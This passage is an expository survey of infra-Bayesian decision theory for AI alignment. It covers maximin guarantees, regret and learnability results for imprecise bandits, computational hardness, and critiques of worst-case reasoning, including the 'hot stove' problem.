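A true hypothesis of this kind gives a guarantee at once. Let Λ be a law, which returns a credal set Λ(π) for each policy π, and let P_π be the real distribution over histories when the agent follows π. The law is true if P_π belongs to Λ(π) for every policy. In that case, for every policy π and utility function *U*,

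E_{P_π}[*U*] ≥ minimum, over all *P* in Λ(π), of E_*P*[*U*]

This holds because P_π is one of the distributions in the set, and the minimum over a set is never greater than the value of any member. A policy's worst-case expected utility is therefore a lower bound on its real expected utility, and maximin chooses the policy with the highest lower bound.

Suppose a delivery robot can go through a crowded hall or take a longer route around it. The robot's law puts its probability of success between 0.6 and 0.95 in the hall, depending on how people move, and at exactly 0.75 on the longer route. A maximin robot takes the longer route because 0.75 is better than the hall's worst case of 0.6. A Bayesian robot that considers every value in the range equally likely goes through the hall, where it expects a 0.775 probability of success. If people tend to get in its way, its real probability of success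 may be only 0.6. If people make room and the real probability is 0.9, the maximin robot has given up a 0.15 higher probability of success in exchange for a guaranteed 0.75.

When asked why the theory does not use the best case instead, Kosoy replied that no similar guarantee would follow. The inequality shows that the maximum over the credal set is only an upper bound on the real expected utility, which can be very low even when the bound is high.

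The floor applies to expected utility, so the robot on the longer route still fails one time in four. The height of the floor depends on how much the law rules out. A law that allows every distribution is certainly true, but its floor is the lowest possible utility. A useful law must be true and still rule out enough distributions that some policy has an acceptable worst case.

One way to construct such a law is to simplify a detailed model. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers a method that merges states and leaves the dynamics inside them unspecified, while preserving performance guarantees for the full model. For example, a robot's chance of reaching the hall from the kitchen in the next minute might vary from 0.7 to 0.9, depending on where it is standing. A simplified model has a single state, "in the kitchen", with that range of probabilities. A lower bound on performance that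 holds across the range also holds for every position in the kitchen.

The inequality is less helpful to an agent that considers many laws, because the agent maximises a weighted sum of lower expectations, and the true law may have little weight. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, the chosen policy has a total value of *v*, and the true law has a prior weight of *w*. The other laws can contribute at most 1 − *w* to the total, so

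lower expectation under the true law ≥ 1 − (1 − *v*)/*w*

If *v* is 0.99 and *w* is 0.5, the floor is 0.98. If *w* is 0.01, the floor is zero, which the agent would have had anyway. A Bayesian agent has the same problem when the true environment has a small weight. To get a useful floor from a law with a small weight, the agent has to learn.

### How many guarantees take this form

A designer may want a guarantee other than the highest possible minimum. Kosoy has described an unpublished theorem that virtually any such guarantee has an infra-Bayesian form. The designer writes a sequence of increasingly strict requirements, where requirement *n* sets a minimum expected utility *g_n*(μ) for each environment μ, and seeks a policy that meets the strictest requirement possible. Under mild assumptions about the functions *g_n*, there is an infra-Bayesian hypothesis whose best policy achieves this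 aim.

An example shows how the offsets in a-measures make this possible. Suppose a designer sets targets of 0.8 for an ordinary day and 0.3 for a day with a power cut, and wants to minimize the largest shortfall from them. Policy A yields 0.75 on an ordinary day and 0.2 in a power cut, so its largest shortfall is 0.1. Policy B yields 0.65 and 0.3, so its largest shortfall is 0.15. The designer prefers A, but maximin over the two kinds of day selects B, because B's worst result is 0.3 and A's is 0.2.

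Adding an offset of 0.5 to the power-cut case corrects this, since 0.5 is the difference between the two targets. A's values become 0.75 and 0.7, and B's become 0.65 and 0.8. The lower expectations are now 0.7 for A and 0.65 for B, so maximin chooses A.

If each target is the best result achievable in that environment, this procedure is minimax regret, a well-known alternative to maximin. Kosoy says minimax regret reduces to maximin if the hypotheses may depend on the utility function. In this example they do, because the best achievable result, and therefore the offset, depends on the utility function.

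Readers cannot check how general the theorem is without a published proof and a statement of the mild assumptions. Even if the theorem holds as described, it concerns how to express a guarantee and does not show that any policy can meet a demanding guarantee, or that an agent could learn to meet one.

### Regret and learnability

To measure how well an agent learns, infra-Bayesianism compares it with an agent that knows the true law from the start. Let *V*_Λ be the highest lower expectation that any policy has under Λ. The regret of a policy π under Λ is *V*_Λ minus the lower expectation of π. If Λ is true, the inequality above becomes

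E_{P_π}[*U*] ≥ *V*_Λ − (regret of π under Λ)

so an agent with little regret has a floor almost as high as if it had known the law all along. Infra-Bayesian regret, or infra-regret, is the average of these regrets over the laws, weighted by the prior.

A class of laws is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each degree of patience, whose regret under every law in the class approaches zero as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. Gelb extends a classical result to classes of laws. If a countable class is learnable and the prior gives every law in it some weight, then the policies that are optimal under the prior also learn the class.

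The proof starts with any family of policies that learns the class. Its regret under each law approaches zero, so its average regret does too. The benchmark *V*_Λ does not depend on the policy, so the optimal policy has the smallest average regret, which must also approach zero. Regret is never negative, so the regret under a law with weight *w* is at most the average regret divided by *w*. For example, if the average regret is 0.001, a law with weight 0.1 has a regret of at most 0.01. For a law with weight 0.001, the bound is 1, and the agent will need more time before it has any guarantee.

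The research papers by Kosoy and colleagues mostly prove uniform bounds, which hold equally for every hypothesis in a class and need no prior. Their setting is a series of *T* rounds. In each round the learner chooses an action, the environment produces an outcome, and a known function gives the reward. A hypothesis *M* assigns a credal set of outcome distributions to each action. Regret is then

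regret over *T* rounds = maximum, over all environments consistent with *M*, of (*T* × *V_M* − expected total reward)

where *V_M* is the highest worst-case expected reward that *M* gives any action. The environment may change from one round to the next and react to everything that has happened, as long as each distribution it uses lies in the set that *M* assigns to the chosen action. Appel and Kosoy call a class learnable if some algorithm's regret grows no faster than a power of *T* smaller than 1. If regret is 5√*T*, for instance, the learner may lose 500 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.05 per round. Over a million rounds it may lose 5,000, which is only 0.005 per round.

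A learner that meets such a bound need not behave as if the world were always hostile. Suppose arm B always pays 0.5. One hypothesis is that arm A pays at least 0.2 on average, and another is that it pays at least 0.7. If arm A really pays 0.8, both hypotheses are true. The best guaranteed reward is 0.5 from arm B under the first hypothesis and 0.7 from arm A under the second. A learner with low regret under both must eventually average about 0.7 or more, so it cannot stay with arm B. If the class had contained only the first hypothesis, the learner could have chosen arm B forever without any regret. Appel and Kosoy note that, in general, the learner's average reward will match or exceed the highest worst-case value among the true hypotheses.

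Research on adversarial learning more often compares the learner with the best fixed action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of robust decision processes in which regret against that benchmark must grow exponentially with episode length. Their own benchmark avoids this result. Kosoy and Pathak acknowledge, in a comparison with another line of work, that the worst-case value of the true hypothesis is easier to compete with than the best hypothesis in hindsight. These theorems therefore succeed partly because they use an easier benchmark.

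### What is proved about bandits and episodes

Most of the published results concern bandits, which are problems of repeated choice among options called arms. Kosoy's May 2024 thesis introduced imprecise bandits, in which each arm has a fixed credal set of outcome distributions. The learner knows the class of possible hypotheses but not the credal sets themselves. In every round, an adversary picks a distribution from the arm's set, which makes the problem a two-player zero-sum game. Regret measures how far the learner falls short of the value of that game.

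The thesis builds on a standard algorithm, upper confidence bound (UCB). UCB chooses the arm whose payoff could plausibly be highest, given the evidence so far. If the estimate is right, the learner has found a good arm. Otherwise it gets information that lowers the estimate, which cannot happen very often. In the imprecise version, the learner is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what the adversary will do under that hypothesis.

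For hypotheses that place linear constraints on the average outcome, the resulting regret grows as √*T*, up to logarithmic factors. The bound depends on the number of dimensions of the hypothesis class and on the geometry of the constraints, but not on the number of arms or outcomes. It gets worse when the constraints meet the edge of the set of possible outcomes at a shallow angle. No algorithm can improve on √*T* in general, even for ordinary bandits. With *k* arms, every algorithm has regret of at least √(*kT*)/10 in some environment, which is 100 for 10 arms and 100,000 rounds.

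Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper covers a much wider range of problems. It generalises the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary hypotheses that assign one distribution to each action. At any point, the learner has a prediction of what each action will lead to, and it will have trouble distinguishing that prediction from hypotheses that would produce almost the same observations. The coefficient measures how much regret these lookalike hypotheses can cause a learner that chooses its actions as well as possible. A parameter ε sets how close to the prediction a hypothesis must be to count fully as a lookalike.

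With credal sets, a hypothesis matches a prediction perfectly whenever the prediction lies inside its set, so Appel and Kosoy measure the distance from the prediction to the nearest distribution in the set. If the prediction is an 80% chance of rain, a hypothesis that allows anything from 60% to 90% is at distance zero.

The algorithm makes its predictions with a kind of betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market when the market's odds fall outside that hypothesis's set. If the hypothesis is true, the bettor makes money on average from these bets. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, so no bettor can keep making money forever. The market's predictions must therefore become compatible with every true hypothesis.

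For *N* hypotheses, the total error, measured as a squared distance summed over all rounds, is at most ln(2*N*/δ) with probability 1 − δ. With δ = 0.01, this limit is about 12 for a thousand hypotheses and 19 for a million, so it grows slowly with the number of hypotheses.

A market's predictions can be compatible with a true hypothesis and still lead a learner to choose the worse arm. Suppose the hypothesis guarantees at least 0.7 from one arm and exactly 0.85 from another. If the first arm yields 0.8 and the market keeps predicting 0.9 for it, the prediction never contradicts the hypothesis, but a learner that relies on it will keep choosing the first arm. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor that makes money whenever the market overestimates the reward, which limits the total overestimate to roughly √*T*.

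The algorithm chooses its actions to keep the decision-estimation coefficient low. Its regret is at most about 2*T* times the coefficient, plus the overestimate, where ε shrinks as 1/√*T*. If the coefficient is proportional to ε, regret grows as √*T*. More generally, the class is learnable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and accurate estimation is possible. No algorithm can learn the class if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε.

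Between these extremes, the theory's bounds on regret are looser. When the coefficient shrinks as √ε, for example, the upper bound grows as *T*^(3/4) and the lower bound only as *T*^(1/2).

Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to two problems that already had bounds. One is the linear bandit from Kosoy's thesis, where *Z* is the dimension of the hypothesis class. The other is reinforcement learning in *T* episodes of *H* steps each, with *S* states and *A* actions. The learner picks a policy for a whole episode and then observes everything that happened. The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and, for the bandit, the terms that describe the geometry.

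| Problem | Earlier bound | Appel and Kosoy's bound |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bandits | *Z*²√*T* | *Z*√*T* |
| Episodic reinforcement learning | *H*²(*SAT*²)^(1/3) | *H*√(*S*³*AT*) |

The new bandit bound depends on *Z* in the same way as the bound for ordinary linear bandits, so imprecision does not worsen that dependence. For the episodic bound, Appel and Kosoy assume that an episode's total reward is bounded by about 1, which accounts for one of the two factors of *H* in the earlier bound. After removing that factor, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new episodic bound is smaller than the earlier one only when the number of episodes, *T*, exceeds *S*⁷*A*, which is 40 million for 10 states and 4 actions.

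The same idea extends to prediction. Kosoy announced the paper *Ambiguous Online Learning* in June 2025. Kosoy and Pathak mention it alongside a framework in which each hypothesis assigns a set of acceptable labels to each case. The learner has to guess any one of the labels in the true hypothesis's set. The benchmark is a learner that knows the true hypothesis but not which label in the set the adversary will pick, and it corresponds to the benchmark in the bandit results.

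### Whether a computer can run the learner

The 2024 and 2025 bounds are stated in terms of rounds of experience and don't account for the computation needed in each round. Appel and Kosoy say their algorithm for episodes is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could achieve regret of order √*T*. Kosoy and Pathak's October 2026 paper addresses this gap for a class of linear bandits.

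In this setting, an arm is a list of numbers, such as the positions of several dials, and an outcome is another list, such as several measurements. The reward is a known weighted sum of all these numbers. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that relate the dial positions to the average measurements. After the learner chooses an arm, the adversary may pick any distribution of measurements whose average satisfies the true hypothesis's equations.

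For example, suppose there are two dials and two measurements. The two dial positions form a point within distance 1 of the origin, as do the two measurements. The reward is the sum of the measurements. According to the true hypothesis, the first measurement averages half the first dial's position, and the second is unconstrained. If the first dial is at 0, the adversary can make the second measurement −1, for an average reward of −1. If the first dial is at 1, the first measurement averages 0.5, so the second can average no lower than −√0.75, or about −0.87. The average reward is then at least about −0.37, the best the learner can guarantee.

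Kosoy and Pathak assume that the possible arms and outcomes each form a ball, which is the set of all points within a fixed distance of a centre. They also assume that every arm has at least one outcome that satisfies the equations, and that the solutions do not come close to merely touching the surface of the outcome ball. A number *S* between 0 and 1 measures how well the equations meet this last condition. Part of the regret bound is proportional to (1 + 1/*S*)², which rises from 4 to 121 as *S* falls from 1 to 0.1.

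The simpler algorithm maintains a region of arm and outcome combinations that it treats as possible. The region is tiny at first, so the learner starts by optimistically assuming that the adversary has few options. It picks the arm with the best worst case within the region, or an arm that the region contains no information about, and plays it for a block of *n* rounds. If the average outcome falls outside the region, the learner expands the region to include it. The learner never needs to learn about options that the adversary does not use.

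The number of expansions grows as the logarithm of *n*, and each adds at most about *n* to the regret. The other blocks, at most *T*/*n* of them, add about √*n* each. Ignoring logarithms, total regret is therefore about *n* + *T*/√*n*, which is lowest when *n* is about *T*^(2/3). For a million rounds, that means blocks of 10,000 rounds and a regret of order 10,000.

The better algorithm checks the running average after every round and ends a block as soon as the evidence against the current region is strong enough. This reduces the regret to order √*T*, or about 1,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found this improvement while working from their notes. Ordinary linear bandits are a special case of the problem, so their lower bound of order √*T* applies here too, and the new bound is the best possible up to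 logarithmic factors.

Both algorithms run in polynomial time, meaning their computation grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of rounds and the size of the problem's description. Kosoy and Pathak also require regret to grow no faster than *T* raised to a fixed exponent below 1. If they required only that average regret approach zero, a designer could make a very slow learner count as efficient by postponing its heavy computation until enough rounds had passed.

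Each of three small changes to the setting makes finding the best arm NP-hard, even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. The first change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all the ways of dividing a total of 1 among a list of alternatives. The second replaces the ball of arms with a shape that has flat faces and many corners, such as a high-dimensional cube. The third lets the coefficients of the outcome in the equations depend on the arm.

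An efficient learner would solve this planning problem too. One could simulate the adversary, let the learner play against it for long enough, and then pick the arm it played in a random round. Therefore, if planning is hard, learning is also hard.

Learning can be hard even when planning is easy. Kosoy and Pathak construct a problem in which each arm is a set of *k* points in a network, and under each hypothesis one such set is the best. An agent that knows the hypothesis chooses that set. A learner that does not know the hypothesis sees the same network in every round, and its reward is the fraction of pairs in its chosen set that are joined. If the network contains a set of *k* points that are all joined to one another, the learner's observations are consistent with the hypothesis under which that set is the best. To achieve low regret, the learner must then find such a set, which is a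 standard NP-hard problem.

Hardness results concern the worst instances, so efficient algorithms could still work well on typical ones. But the simplex is a natural set of outcomes, because the probability distributions over any finite list of alternatives form a simplex. The 2024 and 2025 theorems therefore guarantee low regret in some problems where no efficient algorithm can achieve it, unless a widely believed conjecture is false. Kosoy and Pathak describe their result as "a small step" towards the efficient learners that alignment may need.

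### From low regret to a safe agent

A regret bound shows that an agent is safe only if further premises hold. The hypothesis class must contain a true hypothesis, and that hypothesis must rule out enough to make its worst-case value acceptable. If the best guaranteed utility under a law is 0.1, an agent with zero regret is guaranteed only 0.1. The law must also stay true while the agent acts, including after the agent has changed how people and other systems respond to it. Critics doubt that useful laws would be much easier to write down than complete descriptions.

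Mistakes must also be recoverable. In all the bandit results, the same arms are available in every round, and in the reinforcement learning result, every episode starts afresh. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a regret of 1,000 over a million rounds could include 1,000 complete failures, at any time. AISI makes the same point about online training, where a bound on average regret still allows single errors, and one error in a high-stakes setting could cause large-scale harm. A learner that falls into a trap may never reach the later rounds in which its average would have improved.

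The utility function must be the right one. Kosoy and Pathak's learner is given the reward function from the start, as is Appel and Kosoy's, and the proofs hold for whatever function the designer supplies. If that function omits something people care about, the worst-case guarantee does not cover it.

Finally, the agent must be able to do the computation. AISI asks for guarantees about agents that can run on the hardware of the largest AI systems. Citing Kosoy's work, it contrasts these agents with theoretical stand-ins such as Solomonoff inductors, which no computer could run exactly. Kosoy and Pathak prove that an efficient learner exists when the sets of arms and outcomes are Euclidean balls and the constraints are linear. They leave open which richer classes of hypotheses have an efficient learner.

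## The case that worst-case reasoning is unjustified or promises too little

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised infra-Bayesianism for the Alignment Newsletter, saw nothing in the theory that forces an agent to plan for the worst case. The obvious justification is risk aversion, but Shah noted that human risk aversion looks quite different from literal worst-case reasoning, and that none of the early results seemed to depend on it. Shah suspected that best-case reasoning would give the same results if the rest of the theory changed to match, and that many other rules might work too.

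### Best case, worst case and mixtures of the two

Shah was right about Newcomb's problem, as Kosoy agreed. Best-case planning also leads to one-boxing if mistaken predictions bring an infinite loss, so the theory's success on that problem is no evidence for worst-case planning in particular. Kosoy's defence is that only the worst case gives a lower bound on expected utility. This will persuade only readers who want such a bound enough to give up some average performance for it.

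Another commenter objected that worst cases can be arbitrarily far from average ones. In the worst case, a person has a stroke in the next few seconds, but nobody chooses a plan by how well it would work in that case. Kosoy described the theory as assuming the worst "only of that which is not only unknown but unknowable", and replied that one of the laws in the agent's prior can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke. If that limit is one in a million and utilities lie between 0 and 1, the possibility of a stroke changes the value of any plan by at most a millionth.

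A harsher critic thinks that this leaves no useful width for the credal sets. If they are wide enough that the agent needs little knowledge, every action looks catastrophic and the agent can only pick the least catastrophic one. Making them narrow enough to avoid this requires the agent to know nearly as much as a Bayesian. The critic gave no proof, and whether the objection holds must depend on the problem. For example, an agent that knows only a limit on other cars' speeds can't predict much about where each car will go, but it may still be able to keep a safe distance.

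The same critic holds that well-known theorems support maximising expected utility under a single distribution, and that nothing comparable supports maximin. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms are a partial answer, but the complaint also has a concrete version. Suppose a ball is drawn from an urn containing red and black balls in unknown proportions. A red ticket pays 100 dollars if the ball is red, and a black ticket pays 100 dollars if it is black. A fair coin toss decides whether a mixed ticket becomes red or black, so its expected value is 50 dollars whatever the urn contains.

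Before any of this, another fair coin decides the agent's options. The agent can always take the mixed ticket, and the alternative is the red ticket plus 1 dollar on heads or the black ticket plus 1 dollar on tails. If the agent waits for the coin and then compares lower expectations, it finds 1 dollar for the coloured option and 50 for the mixed ticket, so it takes the mixed ticket either way and averages 50 dollars. Taking the coloured option either way would average 51 dollars for every possible urn.

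This defeats an agent that applies maximin separately to each choice. An infra-Bayesian agent compares whole policies, and taking the coloured ticket both times has a worst-case expectation of 51. When the coin lands heads, the agent's evaluation still includes an offset for what the black ticket would have paid on tails. The urns that are bad for the red ticket are good for the black one, so the agent keeps to its plan. This reply works only for someone who accepts that the tails branch should still count after heads, which is the disputed part of the update rule.

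### Which decision rules allow learning

Shah also asked what makes some rules work and others fail. A natural family to test goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who scored each option by its best and worst cases together:

score = α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility)

Maximin is the case α = 1, and best-case reasoning is the case α = 0. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), Hurwicz was less interested in this formula than in the class of rules that depend only on the best and worst cases. The weights on the two cases might, for instance, change with the distance between them.

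Kosoy has shown that whatever action a Hurwicz agent chooses, some maximin agent would choose it too. One can build the maximin agent's credal set by mixing each distribution in the Hurwicz agent's set, with weight α, with the distribution in that set that is best for the chosen action, with weight 1 − α. Maximin over the new set selects the same action.

Suppose action A succeeds with a probability between 0.2 and 0.9, and action B is always worth 0.5. With α = 0.5, A scores 0.55, so the Hurwicz agent chooses it. Averaging each probability in A's range with 0.9 gives a new range of 0.55 to 0.9, and maximin over that range also chooses A. This works in general because the preferred action's worst case under the new set equals its Hurwicz score, while no other action's worst case exceeds that action's own Hurwicz score. When α = 0, the new set contains a single distribution, so the agent is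 an ordinary Bayesian.

The two agents make the same choice but have different guarantees. Suppose A really succeeds with probability 0.2, which the original credal set includes but the new one excludes. The agent then gets 0.2, although the worst case in its new set was 0.55. Kosoy offers the construction only to readers who already accept Hurwicz's rule, and adds that it can produce a strangely biased prior when the utility function is complicated.

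Kosoy has also tested decision rules by whether an agent can learn to follow them. Here a decision rule *D* is any continuous function from credal sets over *k*-step histories to numbers. It evaluates a policy π under a law Λ by the *k* steps that begin at a random time, which is *n* with probability (1 − γ)γ^*n*. The closer the discount factor γ is to 1, the more weight the distant future gets. The law supplies a credal set Λ_γ(π) for those *k* steps, and the best policy maximizes *D*(Λ_γ(π)). For maximin, *D* is the lower expectation of a reward function.

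As with regret, a class of laws is learnable with respect to *D* if some family of policies π_γ satisfies, for every law in the class,

(maximum, over all π, of *D*(Λ_γ(π))) − *D*(Λ_γ(π_γ)) → 0 as γ → 1

Maximin passes this test for a broad class of laws with finitely many states, as long as the agent can always get from any state to any other. The Hurwicz rules also pass, for every α. Rules under which enlarging a credal set never lowers its value also seem to pass. Kosoy finds such rules uninteresting, because the agent can essentially assume that its uncertainty will be resolved in its favor.

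Some natural rules fail, including one that adds the worst case for one reward to the worst case for another, even when no single distribution is bad for both. This rule would value a red ticket and a black ticket from the unknown urn at zero, although the pair always pays 100 dollars. In general, classes that are learnable under maximin are not learnable under such a rule.

Kosoy leaves open whether any learnable rule lies outside the Hurwicz family and the rules that favour larger sets. Such a rule could lead to a generalisation of infra-Bayesianism. If none exists, Kosoy sees a new kind of justification for maximin, since the classical axioms do not involve learning. That justification would still be incomplete, because best-case reasoning and every mixture of best-case and worst-case reasoning are also learnable. The only reason to choose maximin over them is wanting a guaranteed minimum,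 so Shah's objection holds against the formalism but not against a designer who wants that guarantee.

### Whether the credal set describes the world

The value of a guaranteed minimum depends on the credal set, and Shah asked what determines the set. In one example, the even bits of an infinite sequence come from a fair coin and the odd bits come from another agent. A bettor can't model that agent but suspects it chooses 1 slightly more often than 0. A risk-averse bettor would place a small bet on 1. A bettor who wanted the credal set to reflect the evidence might have Knightian uncertainty about the odd bits and never bet on them. If the set has to express both the evidence and an attitude to risk, the two may conflict.

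Kosoy's first answer was that an ordinary credal set never leads to a small bet when utility is linear in money. If a bettor with 100 dollars stakes *x* on the outcome 1 at even odds, expected wealth is 100 + (2*q* − 1)*x*, where *q* is the probability of a 1. When *q* lies between 0.45 and 0.65, the lowest expected wealth is 100 − 0.1*x*, so the bettor stakes nothing. Raising the lower bound to 0.55 changes this to 100 + 0.1*x*, so the bettor stakes everything.

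Infradistributions allow intermediate bets. Suppose one a-measure has *q* = 0.6 and no offset, and another has *q* = 0.3 and an offset of 30 dollars. A stake of *x* is then worth 100 + 0.2*x* under the first and 130 − 0.4*x* under the second. The smaller value is highest at *x* = 50, where both equal 110.

Shah was not satisfied, because this seemed to pick a set that rationalises the bet instead of deriving the bet from the facts. Kosoy replied that an ordinary credal set is a claim about reality, and that it gives the agent a lower bound on its expected payoff only if the true distribution lies inside the set. With offsets, the lower bound varies with the true distribution. The bettor who stakes 50 dollars can expect at least 110 dollars if *q* is 0.6, but only 80 if *q* is 0.3.

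Appel added that a mathematical duality connects the two readings. Any way of valuing gambles that is averse to risk, and that never values a better gamble below a worse one, is equivalent to taking the worst case over some set of a-measures. The theory can therefore represent risk aversion, but the duality also supports Shah's worry, because an observer who sees only the bets cannot tell whether the set reflects the agent's evidence or its preferences.

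Appel's other answer was that the agent does not have to settle on one set. It can have one law that leaves the odd bits completely open and another under which they are partly predictable. Such an agent would probably bet on the odd bits now and then, and stop if it kept losing.

For example, suppose that under the second law each odd bit is 1 with probability at least 0.6, whatever came before. The agent bets 1 dollar on each of 10,000 odd bits and stops for good if it is ever 20 dollars down. Under the first law, the agent loses at most 20 dollars. Under the second, the chance of ever being 20 dollars down is at most (2/3)^20, or about 0.0003, so the agent can expect to win about 2,000 dollars. Even if the second law has a weight of only 0.05, the policy is worth about 0.05 × 2,000 − 0.95 × 20 = 81 dollars, while refusing to bet is worth 0.

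Shah thought this made sense, and it does answer the original example. But a designer must still decide which uncertainty to put inside a law and which to spread across several laws. In the earlier example, an agent guesses the flips of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. If a single law contains every possible bias, the agent can alternate between guessing heads and tails forever. It will be right half the time whatever the bias, and no policy can guarantee more, because the coin may be fair. The agent therefore has no regret even though it never learns anything.

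If each bias has its own law, an agent with low regret must learn. When the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the agent must eventually guess correctly about 90% of the time. Both agents started with the same list of possible coins. Evidence can show that a law is false, but it does not determine how a designer should group the possibilities into laws.

As a rule of thumb, the theory suggests giving a separate law to anything the agent should be able to learn and exploit. This requires fairly little extra experience, since the estimation error in Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, but it may require a great deal of computation.

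### Low regret and wasted luck

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023) examines how much a regret guarantee implies about behaviour when no hypothesis completely describes the environment. David Matolcsi, who had studied infra-Bayesianism on a research fellowship with Kosoy, starts from results that hold in both frameworks. If every finite subset of a countable hypothesis class is learnable, the whole class is too. Bandits are always learnable, and so are environments with finitely many hidden states if the agent can always get from any state to any other. Kosoy proved the infra-Bayesian version of the last result.

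The proof for infra-Bayesian bandits is short. The agent usually plays the action with the lowest average loss so far, and tries the others at a rate that falls towards zero but never reaches it. Suppose that, under the true law, some action has an average loss of at most *L*, whatever the adversary does. Because the agent keeps sampling that action, the average loss it observes there is at most *L* in the long run. It will switch away from any other action whose average rises above *L*, so its overall average loss settles at *L* or below.

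An algorithm can meet such a guarantee and still perform badly in environments outside its hypothesis class. Suppose one action leaves reward unchanged and another lowers it by 0.1 and never does any good. A classical agent that considers only bandits could take the harmful action as long as the observations strictly alternate between 0 and 1, then switch permanently to the harmless action after the first exception. If both observations are equally likely, it takes the harmful action only twice on average, and no bandit raises that average above 2.2. The policy therefore has very low regret for every hypothesis in the class, but if the observations always alternate, it takes the harmful action forever.

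Matolcsi concedes that the policy is contrived, since no one has shown that real training would produce it. But it does show that low regret inside a hypothesis class does not guarantee sensible behaviour outside it. A richer class can include the alternating sequence but will always leave out some other simple sequence. For example, no hypothesis with finitely many states can fully predict the sequence with a 1 at every square-free position (a number not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1) and a 0 everywhere else.

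An infra-Bayesian agent does better here, because it can use a law that describes part of the sequence. One such law is that every position divisible by 4 or 9 has a 0, and the others can be anything. Suppose the agent's loss is 1 for each 1 it observes and 0 for each 0. About 60.8% of positions are square-free. Under this law, the adversary can put a 1 at two thirds of all positions, for an average loss of 0.667.

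If the agent took the costly action whenever it saw the square-free pattern, the adversary could produce that pattern and cause an average loss of 0.608 + 0.1 = 0.708. This is more than 0.667, so the habit has regret under the law, and an agent that has learned the law must drop it. But if the useless action cost only 0.05, the total would be 0.658. The adversary would do better to send as many 1s as possible, so a habit of wasting 0.05 every round would add no regret. More detailed laws leave less room for waste:

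| Positions where the law requires a 0 | Largest share of 1s the law allows | Largest waste per round that adds no regret |
|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 4 | 0.750 | 0.142 |
| Multiples of 4 or 9 | 0.667 | 0.059 |
| Multiples of 4, 9 or 25 | 0.640 | 0.032 |
| Multiples of 4, 9, 25 or 49 | 0.627 | 0.019 |

The last column is the difference between the loss the law allows and the loss the world actually causes. A guarantee based on worst-case value lets the agent waste that much in every round, because the agent would still do no worse than the law's worst case.

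Over a long plan, a slightly loose bound on each step can remove nearly all of the guarantee. Suppose a job has 20 steps and is worth 1 if they all succeed and 0 otherwise. Each step actually succeeds 99% of the time, so the job's expected value is 0.99^20, or about 0.82. Under the agent's law, each step succeeds at least 90% of the time, which is true but guarantees a value of only 0.9^20, or about 0.12. If abandoning the job at the start is worth 0.15, a maximin agent with this law abandons it and has no regret. With a lower bound of 98% per step, the guaranteed value would be about 0.67 and the agent would do the job.

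The hypotheses that theorists study can be much looser than this. In one family that Appel and Kosoy describe, each hypothesis recommends a single action in each state. It requires only that the reward from that action, plus a score for the next state, average at least some constant. After any other action, anything may happen. Choosing low constants makes it easy for such a hypothesis to be true, but guarantees the agent very little.

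### The hot stove

Matolcsi illustrated the problem of wasted luck with a story. An agent has learned that a hot stove burns its hand, and it expects everything it can't model to go as badly as possible. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. The agent values these surprises more than an unburnt hand, so they can't be an adversary's way of getting it to touch the stove. None of its laws covers this situation, so it may as well touch the stove.

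Kosoy replied that an agent would touch the stove in order to explore, as every learner must, and that early chemists' experiments might have looked just as foolish. Matolcsi answered that the agent had already explored, and that good weather should not cancel what it had learned about stoves. Kosoy granted that a regret bound does not rule out touching the stove, but argued that natural algorithms would not behave this way. An algorithm like UCB occasionally picks a hypothesis that fits the evidence and follows the best policy under that hypothesis, so it would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile.

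An algorithm published since then supports Kosoy on this point, at least for bandits. In the simpler of Kosoy and Pathak's two learners, the region of possible outcomes only grows, so the estimate of an arm's worst case can fall but never rise, even after a surprisingly good outcome. The learner returns to a bad arm only if no other arm has a higher estimate. But the regret bound alone does not imply this behavior.

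Kosoy also looked for a stronger requirement that would exclude the stove. One candidate, "robust optimality", requires a policy to stay optimal when the law includes a little random noise. For example, suppose an agent knows nothing about its observations, and a bad observation gives a loss of 1 while the useless action gives a loss of 0.1. The policy "take the useless action after each good observation" is optimal in the worst case, because the adversary never sends a good observation. With noise, good observations sometimes arrive by chance and the policy incurs extra loss, so only the policy of always taking the zero-loss action remains optimal.

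Kosoy soon found that the requirement makes no sense as a general demand on learners, because several laws can be true at once and there may be no policy that is optimal for all of them. A weaker version requires robust optimality only under some more detailed law, but the useless action might cause good observations under that law, which would allow the habit again. Ruling this out requires assuming that observations do not depend on actions. Kosoy suspected that a consistent version would also need randomness that the adversary cannot observe, which would lose at least some of the theory's success with Newcomb-like problems.

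Kosoy tentatively concluded that an infra-Bayesian agent may have to touch the stove occasionally, because a rich enough prior always includes some way that touching it could help. An ordinary Bayesian does better in one narrow case. Matolcsi shows that a Bayes-optimal agent never takes an action that is worse whatever happens, provided it is certain that its actions do not affect its observations and it gives every finite sequence of observations nonzero probability.

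### Whether better laws or priors would help

Another possible remedy is a set of laws such as "the stove burns, and everything else causes an average loss of at most *c* per round", with one law for each value of *c*. After a run of good luck, the agent would learn that the rest of the world is fairly harmless, and the surplus would disappear. Matolcsi points out that the averaging period is hard to specify. Any fixed period fails when good and bad runs keep getting longer, as with the coin whose runs doubled in length.

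Averaging over the agent's whole lifetime does not work either, because the law would then depend on the discount factor, and the definition of learnability holds the laws fixed while the discount factor varies. If laws could depend on it, one law could make a stove burn the agent for half its expected lifetime and then turn things to gold. The agent could test that law only by spending half its life touching stoves.

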